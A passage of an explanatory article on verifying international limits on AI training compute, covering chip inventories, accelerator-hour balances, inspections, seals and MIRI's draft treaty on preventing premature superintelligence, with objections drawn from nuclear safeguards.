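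They regard a list of chip locations as much less sensitive than information about how the chips are used, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declarations of use include a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which a thief could copy and use to run the model. The declarations would therefore go into computers that both sides had secured, and those computers might release only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". A longer answer would help the verifier resolve a discrepancy, but even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm.

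How often to inspect depends on how much computing a cheater could do between visits. If inspectors came every 90 days, 322 stolen chips would be enough to complete the smaller run before the next visit. Detecting that loss would take 927 checks a quarter, or 3,708 a year, compared with 3,676 for one annual inspection. Quarterly inspections would therefore detect a loss sooner with about the same number of checks, but inspectors would have to travel four times a year instead of once.

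For declarations in general, Baker and colleagues estimate that checking several times as often costs about that many times as much. They see little point in saving a few hours if governments then take days to respond.

### When the numbers do not match

The IAEA usually responds to some unclear findings by re-establishing the inventory, which is slow and expensive but possible. A chip verifier could do the same. If its inspectors found one chip missing in 300 checks, they could examine all 100,000 and list the missing ones.

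An unexplained 30 million hours would leave no such list. The verifier might improve its estimate of utilization, re-run more of the declared jobs or ask the company for records of failed runs, but nobody can go back and measure last month's computing. This makes it important to agree on a procedure in advance. Baker and colleagues list five responses, from mild to severe:

- The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides.
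- It investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by sampling more jobs.
- It uses more intrusive methods, such as letting people read code that normally only secured computers would see.
- It demands that the company switch off some or all of its accelerators during the investigation.
- The other parties impose part of a penalty, so that nobody can build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

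A pause would stop any violation at the invented site, but a week without its chips would cost $34 million at $2 per accelerator-hour. If a company had to switch off its chips after every weekly alarm, a 5% false alarm rate would cost it about $87 million a year even if it never broke the rules. Requiring a pause after every alarm would only be reasonable with a much higher alarm level, which would let larger hidden runs go undetected.

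### Four claims to verify and six ways to do it

The accounts do not cover everything that a verifier needs to know. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four subgoals:

- Declared work happened as the company described it.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- Known data centers did no large amount of undeclared work.
- Nobody has undeclared data centers or large scattered groups of chips.

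The framework adapts the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Re-runs and workload certificates serve the first subgoal, a balance of hours serves the third, and a chip inventory serves the fourth. The second involves tests of, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and no form of accounting can replace them.

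Baker and colleagues argue that the whole system is about as strong as the subgoal where a violation is easiest to hide. If inspectors at the invented site made 300 random checks of chips and closed one balance a year with a 1% error, a company that removed enough chips for the larger run would face a 99% chance of detection, compared with 48% if it used the chips where they stood. More chip checks would therefore not raise the verifier's overall chance of catching a determined cheat until the balance improved.

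A company could also split the violation by doing half of the computing on stolen chips and half on site. Baker and colleagues would guard against this by setting the limit for each subgoal at half of the overall limit. Here a split would be a mistake for the company, because removing 793 chips would by itself carry a 91% chance of detection.

Not every agreement needs all four subgoals. A cap on the number of chips a country owns requires only a search for undeclared chips, since it does not restrict how chips are used. A rule that a company must run the model it has promised to customers requires only proof that the declared work happened. A ban on certain kinds of training needs more, because the verifier must show how much of the computing was training before it can check whether that training was allowed.

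Baker and colleagues propose six redundant "layers", each of which could in principle meet all four subgoals. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors (such as power meters) combined with re-runs. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

People who know about an undeclared data center can report what the accounts miss. They would include builders, suppliers and maintenance workers, as well as model developers, who can number in the hundreds (Meta's paper on Llama 3 listed 529 contributors). Baker and colleagues suggest that employees take turns visiting an office controlled by the verifier, each for the same length of time, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

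The weakness is that a government could confine the secret to a few loyal people. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI systems might do more of the work, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

### A draft treaty with both accounts

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to put these elements into legal language. It aims to stop anyone from building AI that substantially exceeds human ability at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

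Part of the draft is an item account. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, governments would submit a register of these chips with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and they would update it at least every 90 days. They would announce every transfer at least 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working chips until the coalition's technical body had certified their destruction, so a government could not take a working chip off the register by reporting it as scrap.

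The rest concerns use. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only permitted techniques. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 operations.

These limits are far below what a balance of hours can detect at a large site. The invented data center could do 10^22 operations in about four minutes and 10^24 in seven hours. Scher and colleagues therefore propose continuous on-site verification, using some combination of inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, features in the chips, declared workloads and re-runs. This is closer to the IAEA's approach at Rokkasho, where inspectors watch the process as well as measuring the material, than to a balance closed once a year.

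The rules for disputes would also have to work quickly. Under the draft, a government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. In five days, the invented site could do 1.7 × 10^25 operations, 17 times the limit. This timetable is short by diplomatic standards, but it offers protection only if inspectors keep watching the chips, or somebody switches them off, during the talks.

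The draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a group would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, even at 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic. At the slower speed assumed for the invented site, a group would need five years, so five groups working together could reach that total in one year. The draft would prohibit owners from linking small groups to evade the limit.

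Finding violators would be harder. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could locate data centers with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The draft would therefore rely on sales records, informants and inspections of suspected sites to complete the item account. Governments would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

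### Sealing idle chips

One clause in the draft treaty avoids the need to measure use. If the technical body decided that it could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off, and inspectors or approved devices would continually confirm that they stayed off.

The draft does not specify a method, but seals would work well. A sealed rack without power cannot compute, so an intact seal shows inspectors that its chips have not been used. They can check the seal without learning anything about the company's models or data.

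Suppose the company says that 14,400 of its 100,000 accelerators, or 200 racks, were idle all year. They account for 126 million accelerator-hours, enough for nine of the larger runs. If the racks stayed switched on, the verifier would have to rule out light work all year. If inspectors had sealed the racks, the company would have to open 23 of them to complete the larger run in a year. Inspectors who then checked 25 seals at random would have a 95% chance of finding a broken one, and checking all 200 would take about a day.

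Sealing helps less with the balance for the accelerators still in use. With 85,600 running and a 1% error, the detection threshold falls from 28.8 million to 24.7 million hours. The verifier could reliably detect the larger run only if the company sealed more than half of the site's accelerators, leaving about 48,000 in use, and the smaller run only if no more than about 2,400 remained in use.

An inspector also has to check that the seal covers every way in. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and a seal on a rack's door would not reveal a cable that entered from the back.

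Owners would have reasons to refuse sealing, since many idle accelerators are spares or reserves for busy hours, and a sealed rack cannot serve customers at short notice. If the 14,400 chips could otherwise be rented out at $2 an hour each, sealing them for a year would cost up to $252 million in lost revenue. Sealing costs least for chips that are waiting for a building, a power connection or a buyer, which are also the chips that remote location checks cannot reach.

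### Objections to the nuclear comparison

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that nuclear safeguards are a good model. The plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has barely changed in decades, but the computing needed for a given AI ability falls every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of about seven.

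At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 3.7 × 10^22 in three years, which three accelerators could perform in a year. To detect the loss of three chips from the invented site with 95% probability, inspectors would have to check 63,160 chips, compared with 3,676 today. Remote identity checks on every chip might make that possible, but the accelerator-hour balance would have no realistic chance of detecting so small a loss.

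Two replies to this both concede the main point. Baker and colleagues say that verification probably cannot keep a particular ability from eventually spreading, but they think it can give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before others catch up. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms and chips. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop the threshold from shrinking. Nuclear safeguards have no equivalent, since nobody has to suppress discoveries to keep the significant quantity at 8 kg.

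Another objection is that ordinary people buy hardware that AI runs on, but they don't buy plutonium. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s. By that measure, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s equals about 48 gaming cards, so a strict regime could cover small businesses and universities.

The argument for accounting for chips is that every other ingredient of AI would be harder to account for. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses, while high-end chips are relatively specialized and occupy large buildings. Baker and colleagues accept that their system would miss small-scale misuse because it stays away from small users. Scher and colleagues set their limit far lower because they fear what even modest training runs might produce as algorithms improve.

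The nuclear record also gives critics some support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons, has probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider a single artificial superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so a similar record would be a failure by their own standard. They acknowledge that a precedent shows governments can carry out a measure, not that it will work.

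They also borrow from other treaties, which weakens the objection that everything depends on the nuclear comparison. Their inspections of suspected sites follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. They cite American meat plants, which cannot slaughter animals without government inspectors present, as a precedent for continuous monitoring of private companies. The closest precedent for sharing measurements is START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each side gave the other almost all the sensor data from its missile tests, along with the means to read it.

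People still disagree about how much failure is tolerable. IAEA inspectors often accept a 90% or lower chance of detection because a government that expects to be caught may not try to cheat. That reasoning is weaker if one successful violation would be irreversible. Several layers of verification would raise the chance of detection. If each of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would do so 98% of the time. But if a small, loyal team kept its secret from whistleblower programs, interviewers and foreign spies, only the three technical layers would remain, and the chance would fall to 88%.
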